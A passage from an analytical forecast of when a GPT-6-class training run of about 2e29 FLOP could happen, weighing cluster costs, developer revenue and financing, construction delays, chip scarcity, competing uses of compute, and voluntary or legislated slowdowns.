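For the first two clusters, the lower figure assumes $4 million per rack. The higher figure combines Infobae's calculation that 400,000 GPUs would draw about 1.2 GW, including cooling, with the $38 billion up-front cost that Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives for a typical one-gigawatt data center.

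The $36 billion figure assumes that chips will do much more computation per dollar. At the rental prices used in Infobae's estimate for Astra ($2.50 to $3.50 per GPU-hour), a GPT-6-class run on Astra's type of chip would cost $70 billion to $190 billion, depending on the number format.

Newer hardware figures also put the cluster at about $360 billion, but they assume training with 8-bit numbers, while the 2025 estimate assumed 16-bit. In the 2026 schedule of future training runs, 5 GW of Rubin chips could do 8e28 FLOP in three months with 8-bit numbers. A run of 2e29 FLOP in four months would need about 9.4 GW, which would cost about $360 billion at $38 billion per gigawatt. If developers had to use 16-bit numbers on the Rubin chips, the cluster would cost about $1.6 trillion. Memory prices could also raise the total, since memory now makes up 63% of the component costs of AI chips, up from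 52% in early 2024.

The much lower estimate of $6 billion for a "GPT-6" run in 2028 covers only chip time. Its target of 250,000 times GPT-4's compute is for effective compute, which includes gains from better algorithms. If algorithms improved 3x a year for five years, the run would need 2.1e28 FLOP, or about $4 billion of chip time at the price above.

The forecaster behind the $360 billion figure objected that algorithmic progress might continue at only 1.5x a year over so many orders of magnitude. At that rate, the same "GPT-6" would need 6.6e29 FLOP and about $120 billion of chip time. The forecaster who gave the lower estimate replied that the cost of reaching a given level of performance would still fall over time. Better algorithms would have that effect at either rate, but they don't make a run of 2e29 FLOP any cheaper, and they give developers a reason to settle for a smaller one.

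### Spending and revenue

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its compute spending is growing 4x a year, and OpenAI's is growing 3x. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Chip time for a GPT-6-class run would therefore cost less than OpenAI currently spends on compute in nine months.

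The cluster is a much larger purchase, even for the whole industry. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the companies it tracks made $156.1 billion of capital expenditures in the first quarter of 2026, up from $140.6 billion the previous quarter, and projects more than $1 trillion for 2027. At $1 trillion a year, a $360 billion cluster would take more than a third of these companies' annual capital spending. Builders could spread the cost over two or three years, but other developers would want their own clusters.

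Revenue has grown fast enough to support this kind of spending. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. It had tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. Growth may already be slowing, since the total nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026 but took about four months to double again. The total is somewhat inflated, because Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own cut.

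According to You and Bye, revenue growth might slow as the industry matures, from 3x a year to 2x, then to 50% and finally to 20–30%. If each rate lasted one year, the combined revenue would still reach about $1.2 trillion by August 2030. A company with half of that could buy the chip time for a GPT-6-class run with 6% of its annual revenue. The chip time is affordable even if growth slows considerably, unless it slows much sooner than this.

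### Who pays before the revenue arrives?

Developers mostly rent their chips, so other companies have to raise the money for the clusters. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Epoch AI, 2026) gives the best-documented example. Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for computing infrastructure in November 2025, when it had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue. Investors have since committed nearly $50 billion of debt to the project.

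About $34.5 billion of this pays for more than 1 GW of Google's TPU chips. A company created for the deal borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which supplies the chips, covers most of any loss on $30 billion of the debt. Investors lent the other $4.5 billion without this protection, at 8.5% interest versus 5.75% for most of the protected debt. Another $15.2 billion is for data centers at five sites, and Google has promised to cover part of the losses if the tenant stops paying rent.

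Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth. Broadcom and its partners describe the chip deal as the first in a series meant to support more than 20 GW for several developers by 2028. That would be more than enough power for a GPT-6-class run. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* puts Anthropic's total commitments above the price of a GPT-6-class cluster, but that money also has to cover everything else the company does.

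But $50 billion is only about a seventh of $360 billion, and the loans work because Google and Broadcom take on much of the risk. They may be less willing to back deals several times as large. The big technology companies also have less spare cash than they did. Epoch AI projected in June 2026 that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Further growth in spending would then depend on borrowing or new investors.

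The Information presents capital, rather than compute, as the main bottleneck. It cites Huang's estimate that a gigawatt can cost up to $50 billion and a McKinsey projection that nearly $7 trillion of investment will be needed by 2030. At Huang's price, the 9.4 GW cluster would cost $470 billion. Funding looks sufficient for Astra's successor, but a GPT-6-class cluster depends on several more years of rapid revenue growth and on lenders who expect that growth to continue.

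### Longer building times

Epoch AI's 2025 argument for expecting a slowdown depends heavily on slower construction, since investors are likely to wait for each tenfold step to pay off before funding the next. In an economic model that Epoch AI discusses, the best policy is to invest $25 trillion in AI immediately, but investors don't behave that way. When Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for chips and data centers in early 2024, chip manufacturers and investors reacted with disbelief.

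If investors decided on a GPT-6-class cluster in late 2027, the best evidence they could have would be early sales of Astra's successor. The new cluster would cost roughly 8 to 16 times as much as the successor's. Investors might accept tenfold increases in cost, and this is about one such increase, so the argument doesn't rule out a GPT-6-class run. But the schedule leaves little time for a disappointing result. If investors waited another year to see how the successor sold, a two- to three-year construction project would finish in 2030 or 2031.

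A GPT-6-class cluster would cost 33 to 60 times as much as Astra's. Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in cost adds a year of delay, which implies a delay of 1.5 to 1.8 years. At its past growth rate, OpenAI would reach 2e29 FLOP between spring 2030 and autumn 2031. With the delay, it would reach that level between late 2031 and mid-2033 if it didn't increase the share of its chips used in the run.

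Epoch AI also gives several reasons why the delay might be shorter:

- xAI built its first Colossus data center in 122 days, when such projects usually take one to two years.
- Developers can apply for permits before they have the money to build.
- Better benchmarks could let investors predict a model's revenue before its release.
- A government could pay for the whole expansion at once.

It considers four months of delay per tenfold increase plausible, which would push a GPT-6-class run back by only six or seven months.

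Spending has sped up since Epoch AI made this argument. OpenAI's compute spending was growing about 2.2x a year then, and its 2026 budget is triple what it spent in 2025. The argument could still prove right, because the longest delays come from building new power plants and chip factories, which developers have only begun to need. But so far investors have been much less cautious than it implied.

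### A limited share of the world's chips

OpenAI and Anthropic have also grown by taking a larger share of the world's chips, which can't continue forever. In Epoch AI's illustration, the two companies would have about 80% of the world's AI compute within five years. If several other developers grow as fast, there will sooner be no chips left to take over. The five developers with the most compute already had nearly half of the world's supply at the end of 2025.

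For the leading developers' training compute to keep growing 4x a year after that, the industry would have to more than double its investment annually, even though chips get about 30% more cost-effective each year. From $1 trillion in 2027, investment would rise to more than $8 trillion in 2030, or nearly 8% of today's gross world product.

If the largest training run grew at 2.5x a year from now, in line with world chip sales, it would reach 2e29 FLOP in late 2031 or 2032. But Epoch AI's illustration allows for faster growth until about 2030, so this limit may matter more for whatever comes after a GPT-6-class model. Epoch AI also doesn't expect progress to stop then. Even with constant investment, the world's stock of chips would keep growing for years, and developers could still train new models.

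Competition for chips is already raising their price. Epoch AI reports that the cost of a GPU-hour rose about 30% in 2026, and that Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. If chips stay scarce, a GPT-6-class run could cost well over $36 billion even as the hardware improves.

### Would the compute go into one run?

A developer that has enough chips for a GPT-6-class run still has to take them from other work. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025, and final training runs have been a small part of the research half. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute that year and $2.7 billion on serving customers, according to Epoch AI.

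Serving customers is probably the strongest competitor to training for chips, because it brings in money immediately. Anthropic's $2.7 billion of chip time supported $4.5 billion in revenue, or about $1.67 per dollar of chip time. At that rate, a developer that used $36 billion of chip time for training would give up about $60 billion in sales, if it had enough customers waiting. Developers can also move chips from research to serving within weeks or months, so a sudden rise in demand could take compute away from a planned run.

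There is good evidence that customers want more computing capacity than providers can supply. Epoch AI estimates that the number of tokens the world's chips can generate is growing 3x to 4x a year, while demand is growing about 10x. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that Anthropic's paying customers ran into usage limits and outages in early 2026. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes at least three occasions when Anthropic's attempts to free up capacity accidentally made its coding agent worse, once for more than a month. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that providers ration flat-rate subscriptions with rate limits and steer users toward smaller models by default.

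Chips are also becoming more productive at running AI agents. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run them grew 4.6x in a year, while its computing power grew only 2.6x. That growth in capacity is still less than half the estimated growth in demand.

The shortage could also affect what developers do with a large run. A dense GPT-6-class model would need about 100 times as much compute per token as one with 400 billion parameters, and few customers would pay for that. A developer could instead use the same number of operations to train a smaller model on more data, if it could find the data. Or it could train the large model and use it mainly to train cheaper ones.

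Experiments and post-training also use chips that could go to pre-training. But post-training counts toward a model's total training compute, so a developer could reach 2e29 FLOP without a pre-training run of that size.

The next table shows how large OpenAI's annual compute budget would have to be for a $36 billion run to take up a given share of it, and when the budget would reach that size, starting from $50 billion in 2026.

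| Share of the budget in one run | Annual budget needed | Year, if spending doubles annually | Year, if it triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (high estimate for Astra) | $1.8 trillion | 2032 | 2030 |
| 5% (a little below OpenAI's share in 2024) | $720 billion | 2030 | 2029 |
| 10% | $360 billion | 2029 | 2028 |
| 20% | $180 billion | 2028 | 2028 |

At Astra's share, OpenAI would need a budget larger than the whole industry's expected investment in 2027. At a 5% share, it could pay for the run in 2030 with spending that only doubles each year. OpenAI would therefore have to return roughly to its 2024 priorities, which seems realistic if it expects a larger model to earn much more. That shift would be less attractive if post-training or better algorithms kept producing similar gains for less money.

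Growing demand also helps make a large run possible. Customers pay for most of the new data centers, and a developer could use some of that capacity for training for a few months. The developer wouldn't have to recover the cost of the $360 billion cluster from one model, which makes the cluster much easier to justify than one built only for training.

### Slowing down on purpose

Developers might also decide that a run of this size is too dangerous, or a government might stop them. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter to the US government. They asked for help building the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary, but did not ask anyone to slow down now (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

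thezvi writes in *AI #179 Part 1* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter and that the number of signatures later passed 1,290. Amodei signed it, as did Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. Altman did not, though he has spoken in Washington about the need to pace development. The letter changes nothing in a compute forecast directly. It does make a later limit more likely, because the companies that would have to obey one have said they want the means to impose it.

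According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), AI leaders increasingly agree that a slowdown may be needed, but slowing down alone would put any company at too great a disadvantage. One company's restraint would also barely change a forecast of the largest training run, since a competitor could do that run instead. It would matter more if only one or two companies had enough chips, which could happen as the share held by OpenAI and Anthropic grows.

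A short pause hardly affects the forecast. Yicai reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had suspended frontier training for two weeks because its safety systems couldn't keep up with its models. When training compute is growing 4x a year, two weeks of growth is only about 5%. The effects of even a year-long pause might be partly temporary. If developers kept buying chips during the pause, they would have more than twice as many when it ended and could start with a larger run than they had planned.

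A legal limit on every leading developer would change the forecast much more. According to thezvi, Amodei published a second essay on pacing the frontier in late 2026, with a five-part plan for legislation and a list of steps Anthropic had already taken on its own. OpenAI has suggested that its measure of pre-training loss could help with pacing.

None of the major US bills on frontier AI had become law by early December 2026. Transformer reported that month that a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it in mid-2027, limits could apply from about the end of 2028. By then, developers would have committed to many of their new data centers, but probably none would have started a GPT-6-class run.

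The effect of a limit would depend on what the government measured. Suppose OpenAI's largest run keeps growing at its past rate until a limit takes effect at the end of 2028. A limit of 2x a year on raw compute would delay a GPT-6-class run from 2030 or 2031 to between mid-2031 and early 2033. A limit of 4x a year on effective compute, which also counts algorithmic gains, would be much stricter. If algorithms improved 3x a year, raw compute could grow by only a third each year, and OpenAI would not reach 2e29 FLOP until between 2035 and 2039. A limit on capabilities would work more like the limit on effective compute, because algorithmic gains would count toward it too.
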